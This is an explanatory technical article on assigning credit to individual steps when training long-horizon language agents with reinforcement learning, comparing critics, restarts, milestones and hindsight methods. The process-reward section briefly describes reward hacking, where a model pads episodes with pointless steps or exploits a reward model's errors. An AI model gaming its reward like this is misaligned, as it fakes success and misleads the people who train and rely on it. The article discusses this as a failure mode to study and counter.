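In the earlier example, an agent runs the existing tests first in half its episodes, and doing so raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%. Suppose longer episodes add more choices, each with its own parameter and two equally likely options, and that none of these added choices affects the result. With a baseline of 0.5, each choice adds 1/16 to the average of $\|\hat g\|^2$. Only the choice of whether to run the tests first contributes to the true gradient, whose squared norm is 1/400. The noise scale is therefore $25H - 1$, where $H$ is the total number of choices.

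| Choices per episode | Noise scale | Similarity with 1,024 episodes | Episodes needed for a similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 249 | 0.90 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 1,249 | 0.67 | 5,300 |
| 5,000 | 124,999 | 0.09 | 530,000 |

The parameter for the early test run gets no noisier as the episode lengthens. The added noise is in the other 4,999 parameters, which move at random. In a real network, all the choices share parameters, so this random movement can damage things the model already does well. Longer episodes also contain more tokens. If the number of episodes needed per batch grows in proportion to episode length, the number of tokens needed for an equally accurate update grows with the square of the length, so episodes 100 times as long need 10,000 times as many tokens.

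### When the gradient itself changes with length

Wei and colleagues point out that their linear bound on the noise scale assumes a true gradient that does not shrink as episodes get longer. It does shrink in the earlier model where $n$ steps must all succeed, each with probability $q$. The success rate is $p = q^n$, and without a baseline only passing episodes contribute to the update. If there is only one right action at each step, all passing episodes contain the same actions and contribute the same vector $v$. The average update is $pv$, whose squared length is $p^2\|v\|^2$, while the average squared length of a single estimate is $p\|v\|^2$. The noise scale is then

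$$\nu = \frac{p - p^2}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p} = q^{-n} - 1.$$

With 99% reliability per step, this gives 1.7 at 100 steps, 151 at 500 and about 23,000 at 1,000. The growth is exponential because the gradient shrinks faster than the variance.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result for tasks made up of $n$ sub-problems, some of which may depend on others. When the only score comes at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $q^{n/2}$, where $q$ is now the chance of solving each sub-problem once its prerequisites are in place. The noise scale is the inverse square of that ratio, so it again grows like $q^{-n}$. *h1* (2025) likewise finds, in a simplified model of multi-step reasoning, that training directly on the full length needs a batch size that grows exponentially with length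 to achieve a fixed fraction of the improvement possible without noise. The improvement possible without noise also shrinks exponentially with length, so a larger batch alone would not solve the problem.

Fu and colleagues also tested this on language models, using one task made of independent arithmetic puzzles and another that applied a series of operations to a matrix, where each result depended on the one before. When the model scored only for getting everything right, the number of episodes GRPO needed grew exponentially with the number of sub-problems. Their theorem predicts much slower growth if the score is the fraction of sub-problems solved. Partial credit keeps the gradient from vanishing, so under some regularity conditions the noise scale grows in proportion to $n$, as in the linear bound.

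A longer episode can also strengthen the gradient if it repeats the same kind of decision. Wei and colleagues trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot for 5, 25 or 200 actions. The squared gradient grew with the number of actions, presumably because the same control rule affects every action. But the noise scale was also higher at longer horizons, so the variance must have grown faster than the squared gradient.

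Language agents make both repeated and one-off decisions. An agent can practise running the tests after each edit dozens of times in one episode, but it may choose a database only once. A longer episode gives it more practice at running tests, while the database choice still gets a single trial and shares its score with more actions. Wei and colleagues caution that their analysis applies most directly to their control tasks. The analysis is less closely tied to actual progress in language-model training, which learns from episodes generated by an older copy of the model, averages over tokens and uses AdamW.

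### Poorly fitting baselines and rare tokens

The group comparison subtracts the same average from the score at every turn, although the chance of success changes during the episode. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, calculate the cost. For an action in situation $s$, a baseline $b$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z\|^2 \mid s\right] \, (b - b^*)^2$$

to the variance, where $b^*$ is the baseline that minimises it. This ideal baseline is usually close to $V(s)$, the chance of success from that situation onwards.

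Suppose an agent passes 30% of its attempts, so the group average is about 0.3. Once it finds the right file, its chance of passing rises to 90%. The average squared difference between score and baseline is then 0.45 with the group average but only 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9, so using the group average makes the update about five times as noisy at that point. If the search fails, the chance of passing drops to 5%. The average squared difference is then 0.11 with the group average and 0.05 with no baseline, so subtracting the average more than doubles the noise.

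Jiang and colleagues looked for this mismatch in agents that answer questions by searching over several turns. They grouped situations where the agents had seen identical search results and estimated the chance of success in each group. The more turns they allowed, the larger the mismatch could become. A critic avoids this problem by predicting the chance of success at each point.

They also write that the variance of the returns for a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. This cannot be literally true of a pass-or-fail score, whose variance is at most 0.25. In the examples above, it is the ratio of noise to gradient that grows exponentially.

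Long episodes can also break the assumption that single actions have gradients of limited size. A network gives each possible token a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient for the chosen token's logit is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.01 for a token with a 99% chance and 0.999 for one with a 0.1% chance. Jiang and colleagues observe that, after several rounds of tool output, models sample more unlikely tokens, such as meaningless or repetitive text. These tokens have an outsized effect on the update, which may explain why filtering them out can prevent training from collapsing.

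Noise can make training collapse because the model generates its own training data. A bad update can lower the success rate of the next batch, whereas in supervised learning the correct answers stay the same and later updates can repair the damage. Training on failed episodes also makes their tokens less likely, which shifts probability to other tokens, whether or not those make sense. According to Jiang and colleagues, training with the group comparison can be stable over short interactions, but reward can drop suddenly when interactions get longer.

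### Puzzles that differ only in length

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so poor results on them do not show that length is the cause. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by constructing tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structure but different numbers of moves. They used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and the simulated shopping site WebShop. In Sudoku, the number of empty cells in the nine-by-nine grid sets the length. The labindex entry on the study, *horizon length*, lists the main model as Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters.

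Greater length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes four levels of training puzzles. Performance collapsed only on the two longer levels, which had 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to two problems that grow with the number of moves. The model finds a complete solution less often, and it becomes harder to tell which moves led to success or failure.

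They then shortened the episodes without changing the agent's goal. One method let the agent combine several moves in one turn, such as filling three cells at once. This made training more stable and raised success rates. According to WisPaper, agents that chose how many moves to combine did better than agents with a fixed number, partly because a fixed number can overshoot the end of the task.

If the model gets each cell right 99% of the time, it completes a 30-cell puzzle 74% of the time, whether it fills the cells one by one or in threes, so the formula $q^n$ doesn't explain why combining moves should help. Combining moves must therefore make the model more accurate on each cell or make the training signal clearer. A clearer signal is plausible, because ten responses instead of thirty share the final score, and they probably contain fewer tokens in total.

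labindex also reports a test in the opposite direction, in which artificially lengthening the horizon again during training led to eventual collapse. This is useful evidence about the cause. If combined moves had helped only by getting the model past a difficult early stage, it should have coped with longer episodes afterwards.

The other method divided the puzzle into subgoals that a program can check, such as completing one of the nine three-by-three boxes, and rewarded each one. At 90% accuracy per cell, a model completes 30 cells only 4% of the time, but it completes a box with three empty cells 73% of the time. With separate rewards, a mistake in the last box no longer counts against the moves that completed the first. According to the plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both methods improved stability and performance across Sudoku, Rush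 Hour and web navigation.

The models also solved puzzles longer than any they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. WisPaper gives the example of a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve puzzles with 45. Accurate individual moves are enough to explain this. If a model completes 25 cells 80% of the time and is equally accurate on every cell, it should complete 45 cells 67% of the time. But puzzles that required a solving technique missing from the training set remained difficult.

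Accuracy per step does not always carry over to longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, after supervised training on four-step workflows, completed every four-step workflow in the test but only 25% of the eight-step ones and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when given a correct record of the earlier steps, its per-step accuracy after the fourth step was 69% on the eight-step workflows and 50% on the sixteen-step ones. At 69% per step, four more steps would all succeed 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. The number of steps was not the only difference, because the longer workflows also gave the model more and larger intermediate results to handle, whereas a longer Sudoku puzzle calls for more of the same kind of move.

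Zheng and colleagues ran a second Sudoku experiment, with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells and a single score at the end. They compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies add random noise to the model's parameters, run whole episodes with the altered model, and move the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. Each alteration applies to a whole episode, so the gradient estimate does not sum a separate term for every action. The two methods were competitive at 5 and 10 cells with equal compute, but at 15 cells evolution strategies beat the best GRPO run by 12.5 percentage points.

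This would be expected if the sum over actions were causing the problem, but the evidence is thin because each test set had 32 puzzles and the lead amounts to about four of them. Evolution strategies also have their own source of noise, because they randomly alter each of the model's 4 billion parameters.

The study by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that length alone can destabilise training, but it tested a narrow range of models and tasks. The main experiments used a much smaller model than leading developers train, although labindex mentions further checks on a 4-billion-parameter model and on the commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The Sudoku puzzles took a few dozen moves, about a hundredth of the 5,000 turns in the multi-day project. They also have fixed rules and exact checks, which make subgoals easy to define. A larger model may remain stable over far more moves,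 and a real project may have no obvious equivalent of a subgoal like completing a Sudoku box.

### Theorems in which length matters little

Some theoretical work suggests that longer episodes need not make learning much harder. It measures difficulty by sample complexity, the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose average score is within a chosen distance of the best possible. It keeps the total reward of each episode between 0 and 1 so that short and long tasks are comparable. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed the open problem of whether sample complexity must grow with the horizon under these conditions.

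In 2020 Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues proved that it need grow only logarithmically, in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* Going from 50 steps to 5,000 multiplies the logarithm by about 2.2, whereas the linear noise bound grows by a factor of 100. Their algorithm was too slow to be practical. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du gave an efficient one in 2021, in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* Over $K$ episodes with $S$ possible situations and $A$ possible actions, its total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most about

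$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The horizon appears only in those factors.

These results are possible because the learner sees the same situations repeatedly. It keeps statistics on where each action leads, uses them to build a model of the environment, and plans with that model. The rules are the same at every step, so a longer episode supplies more observations of them. If the rules can differ from step to step, the required number of episodes again grows in proportion to the horizon.

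A language model trained by policy gradient satisfies the condition on rewards, since a pass-or-fail score never exceeds 1, but it fails the other conditions. The model's situation is the entire text so far, which practically never recurs in a long episode. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, so $S$ grows with length and the dependence on length returns. Policy-gradient training also doesn't build a table of where actions lead or use one to plan. The theorems count episodes, so even if a long task needed no more episodes than a short one, each episode would still take more tokens and more time.

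In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie ask whether learning from final scores is fundamentally harder than learning from a score for every step. One reason to expect so is that a new policy may produce episodes that rarely occur in the existing data. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a 50-action episode, that episode becomes $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely. Data from the old policy would then seem to provide almost no information about the new one.

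Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the penalty need not be exponential. A learner can fit a reward to each step so that the rewards along an episode add up to its final score. Their central lemma shows that if these sums are accurate on the existing data, they remain reasonably accurate for a new policy, as long as the data contain enough examples of the individual situations and actions it visits, even if they don't contain its complete episodes. Learning from final scores then requires more data than learning from step scores by a factor that is at most polynomial in the horizon.

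A polynomial factor can still be large. A factor of $H^2$, for example, would be 2,500 for 50 steps and 25 million for 5,000. The data must also cover the situations that a good policy reaches, which is unlikely when the model has never come close to completing the task. The result also assumes that the learner's candidate reward functions include a suitable one, whereas the group comparison doesn't fit rewards to steps at all. The theorem therefore shows that final scores can, given good enough data, contain the information needed to judge individual steps, but it doesn't show that current training copes with long episodes.

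## Methods that assign credit to individual steps

Other methods try to estimate a separate advantage for each turn or token, whereas the group comparison assigns one advantage to the whole episode. These estimates can come from a trained predictor, extra attempts, checks built into the task, other episodes in the group or a stronger model.

### Critics and bootstrapping

A critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a prediction of the final score, a single number, instead of token probabilities. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the scores the episodes later receive. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that uses a critic, trains the critic alongside the language model.

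If the only score comes at the end, the change in the critic's prediction,

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

estimates what action $a_t$ contributed. After the last action, the actual score takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from step $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

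Suppose an agent attempts a repair in four turns. The critic gives it a 30% chance of passing at the start, 50% once it has opened the right file, still 50% after it runs the tests, and 10% after a bad edit. The agent then submits its work and fails. The four changes are +0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.1, and the advantages depend on λ:

| Turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.30 |
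| Runs the tests | 0 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Makes a bad edit | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Submits | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0, each turn is credited only with its own change in estimated value. Raising λ to 1 adds in all the later changes, and the total is the final score minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, and the useful first turn is penalized for the later mistake. If the critic were always right, λ = 0 would be the better choice. But real critics make errors, and a low λ passes these on to the model as bias that more episodes can't remove. A high λ relies on the actual score, which is unbiased but noisy because it depends on everything that happened later.

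A fixed λ works badly for long episodes. With λ = 0.999 and 10,000 tokens, the final score has a weight of $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00005, in the advantage of the first token. The early tokens then learn almost entirely from the critic's guesses. Wei and colleagues use a correction from an earlier method, VAPO, that adapts λ to the episode length $H$:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

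The final score now has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the start of a long episode, regardless of the episode's length. This weight is 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

Bootstrapping means learning from the critic's prediction instead of the final score. It also allows training before an episode ends, because $V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$ is available after $k$ steps. In principle, a trainer could update the model every hour of the multi-day project instead of waiting 2.3 days. But the critic must eventually learn from finished episodes, and Wei and colleagues train theirs only on final scores. Until enough projects have finished, the critic has little basis for judging a half-finished one.

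Critics use a lot of memory and can be inaccurate. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO* that the critic and its optimiser take up 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, which doubles the total. To check a critic's predictions on competition mathematics, they had the model finish the problem 256 times from each step of a solution and took the pass rate as that step's true value. Their critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in scores. But when a critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

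The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps vary more. Wei and colleagues gave a critic the reference answer and a worked solution, which the model being trained does not see. At the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for a critic without the extra information. Yet the models trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems. The extra information improved the critic's predictions most late in the solution, when few decisions remained.

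### When a critic is worth its cost

Whether a critic helps depends heavily on the batch size. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI compared PPO with the group comparison in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same update rule but computed advantages differently. The experiments included the pendulum and running-robot tasks, mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B (solutions of up to 4,096 tokens), and command-line tasks with Qwen3.5-4B (episodes of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens).

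The table gives the batch size, in episodes, at and above which the group comparison matched or outperformed the critic. A lower α means relying more on the critic's predictions.

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | overtakes at 4 | overtakes at 4 | overtakes at 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | overtakes at 256 | overtakes at 1,024 | overtakes at 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | overtakes at 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
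| Running robot, 5 actions | overtakes at 16 | overtakes at 16 | overtakes at 16 |
| Running robot, 25 actions | overtakes at 4,096 | level at 16,384 | critic still ahead |
| Running robot, 200 actions | level at 256 | critic still ahead | critic still ahead |
| Mathematics | overtakes at 1,024 | level at 1,024 | level at 256 |
| Command-line tasks | not tested | level at 2,048 | level at 2,048 |

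The pattern follows from the tradeoff between noise and bias. The average bootstrapped estimate has a cosine similarity $c < 1$ with the true gradient. The expected similarity for a batch of $B$ episodes is then $c$ times the value in the earlier formula, or about $c/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$.

Suppose the critic has $c = 0.8$ and a noise scale of 1,000, while the group comparison has $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 4,000. With 256 episodes, the critic's update has a similarity of 0.36 and the group comparison's has 0.25. With 16,384 episodes, the similarities are 0.78 and 0.90. The two methods have equal similarity at about 4,300 episodes. Longer episodes raise the noise scale, which tends to move this point to larger batches. Heavier bootstrapping lowers $c$, which tends to move it to smaller batches.

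In the command-line tasks, the model began with an average score of 18.0 on two benchmarks. The results after 200 updates were:

| Batch size | Group comparison | Critic, α = 0.5 | Critic, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic with α = 0.5 and 128 episodes per batch used an estimated 91 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The group comparison needed 512 episodes per batch and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score. With 2,048 episodes per batch, the methods tied, and the group comparison used 18% to 29% less compute than the critic.

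These estimates count generation, training and copying the updated model to the machines that generate text. They leave out about 50 GPU-hours spent preparing the critic, which all the critic runs shared. Adding all 50 to the smallest run brings it to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of 342. The estimates also omit processor time for running the agents' commands. That time grows with the number of episodes, so including it would favour the critic with small batches.

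The evidence on language agents is limited. Each command-line setting had only one training run, and the critics had access to the hidden grading tests. Every run also had a fixed number of updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the group comparison could make up the difference by taking more updates with small batches. Still, critics did best with small batches, and long episodes take so much compute to collect that large batches are less practical.

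### Restarting from the middle of an episode

Instead of training a critic to guess the value of a situation, a trainer can measure it. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, returns to an intermediate point in a solution, has the model finish it $K$ times and averages the scores:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

A step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. Suppose three of nine continuations pass when started just before the model introduces a substitution, and eight of nine pass when started just after. The substitution gets an advantage of 8/9 − 3/9, or +0.56, and every token in that step receives it. The standard error of the difference is about 0.19, so nine continuations are enough to identify this step as useful. They would not reliably detect an effect of 0.1, but the estimate is unbiased for any $K$, so its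 errors average out over many episodes. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model isn't trained on their text.

In tests on mathematics, each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer updates, so the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third.

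This tradeoff gets worse as tasks get longer, because there are more points to restart from and each continuation is longer. Nine restarts from each of the 50 turns of the software repair, with half the episode left on average, would take 9 × 50 × 50,000 = 22.5 million tokens, or 225 times as many as the original episode. For the multi-day project, the restarts would take 22,500 times as many. Restarting only at a few important points would use fewer tokens, but the trainer would have to know which points are important.

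Restarting also requires the environment to return to its earlier state. For mathematics, the trainer can feed the partial solution back to the model. Zhang cautions that this may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state and recommends repeating identical restarts to measure the resulting noise. For an agent, the trainer must also restore files, running programs and anything else that affects what happens next. A snapshot can restore an isolated computer, but it can't return a live website to its earlier state or unsend an email.

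### What logs alone cannot reveal

If a trainer cannot restore the earlier state, records of past episodes may not be enough to determine even whether a step's effect is positive or negative, as Zhang's survey proves.

Suppose an agent sees whether a service has crashed, but the log leaves this out. The service has crashed in half the episodes, and the agent restarts it in exactly those cases. Every episode passes. Two different worlds would produce this log:

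| | Result of restarting | Result of leaving it alone | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | always passes | passes only if the service had not crashed | +0.5 |
| World B | passes only if the service had crashed | always passes | −0.5 |

Suppose that in World A, a crashed service needs a restart. In World B, it would recover on its own, and restarting a healthy service ruins the task. The agent always restarts crashed services and never restarts healthy ones, so the two worlds produce identical logs. Neither more episodes from this agent nor a better algorithm using the same log could show whether the restart was needed.

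If the trainer returns to the same effective state, tries both actions and continues in the same way afterwards, the average difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. If the trainer doesn't restore the state, logs are enough only if, among episodes with the same recorded situation, the choice of action is unrelated to how each action would have turned out and both actions sometimes occur.

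Ordinary policy-gradient training largely avoids this problem. The trainer has the full text the model saw, and the model samples its action at random from known probabilities, so a fact that never reached the model cannot influence its choice. The risk is greater when training uses logs of human work, incomplete records of another agent, or comparisons between episodes that only look alike. Of the 42 methods Zhang's survey examined in detail, 10 explicitly dealt with hidden state and 19 with the difficulty of restoring a state. Critics and other models that score steps may still be useful, but Zhang classes their scores as predictions rather than measured effects unless somebody has checked them against actual continuations.

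### Process rewards and milestones

A process reward model scores each step of an episode as it happens. Its training labels may come from people or from restarts. Math-Shepherd, an early restart-based method that Zhang describes, labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. Restarts take a lot of compute, but they are then needed mainly to create the labels, and the trained model scores new steps with little compute.

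The weakness is that the language model learns to get high scores rather than to solve the task. If training sums the step scores, ten safe but pointless steps at 0.9 each add up to 9, and a disastrous step at 0.1 barely changes the sum. One remedy in Zhang's survey, PURE, uses the lowest future score instead of the sum, so adding pointless steps doesn't help and the disastrous step determines the result.

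In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model takes extra compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth their overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

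Training can do without a learned scorer when a task has visible intermediate results. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, which uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. The milestones divide each episode into segments. If a segment ends in a milestone at turn $t_k$, each action in it, at turn $t$, receives a reward proportional to $0.95^{\,t_k - t}$, so actions closer to the milestone get more. Actions after the last milestone get none.

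BEACON then compares these rewards with the average across episodes that reached the same milestone. Suppose one attempt takes three turns to reach it and another takes six. With a milestone reward of 1, the average reward per turn is 0.95 in the faster attempt and 0.88 in the slower one, and the mean of the two is 0.92. In the slower attempt, the first turn has a reward of 0.77 and therefore a local advantage of −0.14, while the last turn has a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.08. BEACON adds this local advantage to the usual group advantage for the whole episode.

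On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, BEACON raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91.4%, from 72.8% with the group comparison. The gain was largest on tasks labelled long, meaning that the shortest solution takes more than seven actions. Success on those tasks rose from 53.5% to 92.9%.

Wang and colleagues changed parts of the method to test why it works. With five random points in place of the real milestones, success was only 74.2%, so splitting the episode was not enough on its own. With half of the milestones missing, success was still 82.8%. When they removed the whole-episode advantage and kept only the local one, success fell to 23.4%. They explain that local rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach milestones but eventually lead to failure. On WebShop, where milestones correspond more closely to success, the model still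 reached 67.9% after the same change, compared with 56.8% for the group comparison.

The method assumes that how the agent reached a milestone hardly affects what follows. This is reasonable for picking up a cup but less so for software, where two designs can pass the same test on the first day and cause very different amounts of trouble on the third day.

### Comparing turns across episodes

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) finds situations that occur in several episodes of the same group and compares the actions taken there, so it needs no learned scorer or milestones. Suppose three agents reach the same page of an online shop. One clicks a product and completes the task four turns later, while the other two click elsewhere and fail. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the first click has a return of 0.81 and the others have 0. The average is 0.27, so before any rescaling the first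 click gets an advantage of +0.54 and the others get −0.27 each. As in BEACON, this local advantage supplements the one for the whole episode.

The comparison reuses existing episodes and adds almost no computation, but it only works where situations recur. Agents may also reach the same page with different information. If one has already found out the customer's budget, this may influence both its click and its later success, and GiGPO then gives the click some of the credit for the earlier discovery. This is a milder form of the problem with incomplete logs.

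*Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to stored episodes. For each task, the method keeps a running estimate of the success rate, giving older results less weight the more the model has changed. The advantage of a new episode is its score minus that estimate. A store of recent episodes supplies earlier visits to the same situations for comparison. Training then needs one new episode per task instead of a group, which is useful when an episode takes hours. The drawback is that the stored results come from earlier versions of the model.

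### Judging steps in hindsight

Once the outcome is known, an action's value can also be worked out backwards. By Bayes' rule,

$$Q(s,a) = V(s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the model takes the action and $h(a \mid s)$ is how often it took it among episodes that passed. Suppose an agent passes 30% of the time and opens the configuration file in 20% of its attempts, but in 40% of its successful ones. Opening the file then leads to success 0.3 × 0.4/0.2 = 60% of the time, an advantage of +0.3.

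Estimating $h$ directly requires the same action to recur, but language agents rarely phrase an action the same way twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a text-embedding model to identify actions with similar meanings, so that evidence about one informs the estimates for the others. HCAPO, which Zhang's survey describes as adding hindsight to the group comparison, uses a language model to assess earlier steps given the outcome. This requires extra model calls and produces a model-generated assessment rather than a measured effect.

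TRACE instead uses the known answer to a question, in a method that Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed for agents that search for information. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the next call earns

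$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Raising the average log-probability from −5.1 to −5.0 gives a credit of 0.02, while raising it from −0.2 to −0.1 gives 0.41, because the second change closes a much larger share of the remaining gap. The credits for an episode add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so extra calls that find nothing cannot increase the total. In practice, each call receives a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls, because a search may only list links, and the answer becomes likely only when the agent opens one. With this averaging, the guarantee that useless calls cannot raise the total is no longer exact.

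Calculating the probabilities takes an extra pass through the frozen model but no new episodes. The method suits questions with short, known answers. A software repair can have many correct solutions, and a research project may have no known answer, so the probability of one particular answer would be a poor measure of progress.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a summary whenever its context fills up and cite the turns that supplied important evidence. An agent rewarded for citing could cite everything, so the method compares citations across the group of episodes. A search gets extra positive credit if it is cited in at least two successful episodes and no failed ones, and a larger penalty if it is cited in at least two failed episodes and no successful ones. If it is cited in both kinds, the successful episodes lose their bonus for it. The method requires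 little extra text generation because long episodes need summaries anyway, but it can make these comparisons only when agents take similar actions.

The table compares these methods' success rates or accuracies with those of the group comparison. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching a fixed collection of documents.

| Task and model size | Group comparison | GiGPO | Other method |
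|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% | BEACON: 91.4% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | BEACON: 94.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion | 30.0% | 27.7% | TRACE: 35.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 30 billion | 36.4% | 33.0% | TRACE: 42.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 8 billion | 27.7% | 26.1% | Self-Credit: 40.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 38.2% | Self-Credit: 47.0% |

GiGPO clearly outperformed the group comparison on the household tasks but did worse in three of the four search comparisons. A simulated house has few rooms and objects, so situations recur often, whereas searches can branch in many directions. Results on one kind of task are therefore a weak guide to results on another.

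The developers of each method ran the comparisons, and some gains are better supported than others. Tao and colleagues caution that their ablations are single training runs, so small differences mean little. Self-Credit's figures average three runs, but the test set had only 83 questions. Its agents could also summarise their history, while those trained with the plain group comparison could not. A fairer baseline is an agent that can summarise but is trained with equal credit for all turns, which scored 32.1% with the smaller model and 36.9% with the larger. Self-Credit beat that baseline by 8.5 points with the smaller model, or about seven questions. When Yin and colleagues replaced the agent's citations with random ones, the smaller model scored 32.5%, which suggests that most of that gain comes from choosing which turns to credit.

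### Learning from a teacher or from written feedback

On-policy distillation gives the model a signal for every token without working out which tokens affected the outcome. The model in training, the student, writes an episode, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

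If the student gave a command a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −3.9. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +1.4. The student also gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes created, whereas ordinary supervised training on the teacher's episodes covers only situations the teacher reached.

The teacher reads the text in one pass, which takes much less computing time than generating it. It can also grade the beginning of an episode before the episode ends, which makes the method appealing for long tasks. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours. The distillation figure does not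 include the GPU-hours used to train the teacher.

The need for a teacher is also the main limitation. The signal measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not whether it completes the task, so the student copies the teacher's mistakes and gets little help with tasks the teacher cannot do. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as the teacher, although it can use this method to combine several specialised models into one.

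Written feedback can take the place of the stronger model. In the self-distillation method described earlier for error messages, the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its context. Suppose a reviewer writes that a repair fails on empty input. When the model rescores its original output with this comment in context, it would probably assign lower probabilities to the tokens where the code omits the check for empty input and nearly the same probabilities to most others. A single sentence of feedback then directs the correction to a few lines of code. This works only if the feedback is correct and the model can use it to correct its work. Vague praise or a bare "failed" would change few probabilities in a useful way.

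### Use in large production models

Critics were standard in the first generation of chatbots. According to Zhang, preference training for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. DeepSeek then dropped the critic, and most open-source developers did the same after the success of R1. Wei and colleagues report that these developers gave memory use, simplicity and the unreliability of critics' predictions as reasons. Some later research uses critics again, including VAPO for mathematics and code.

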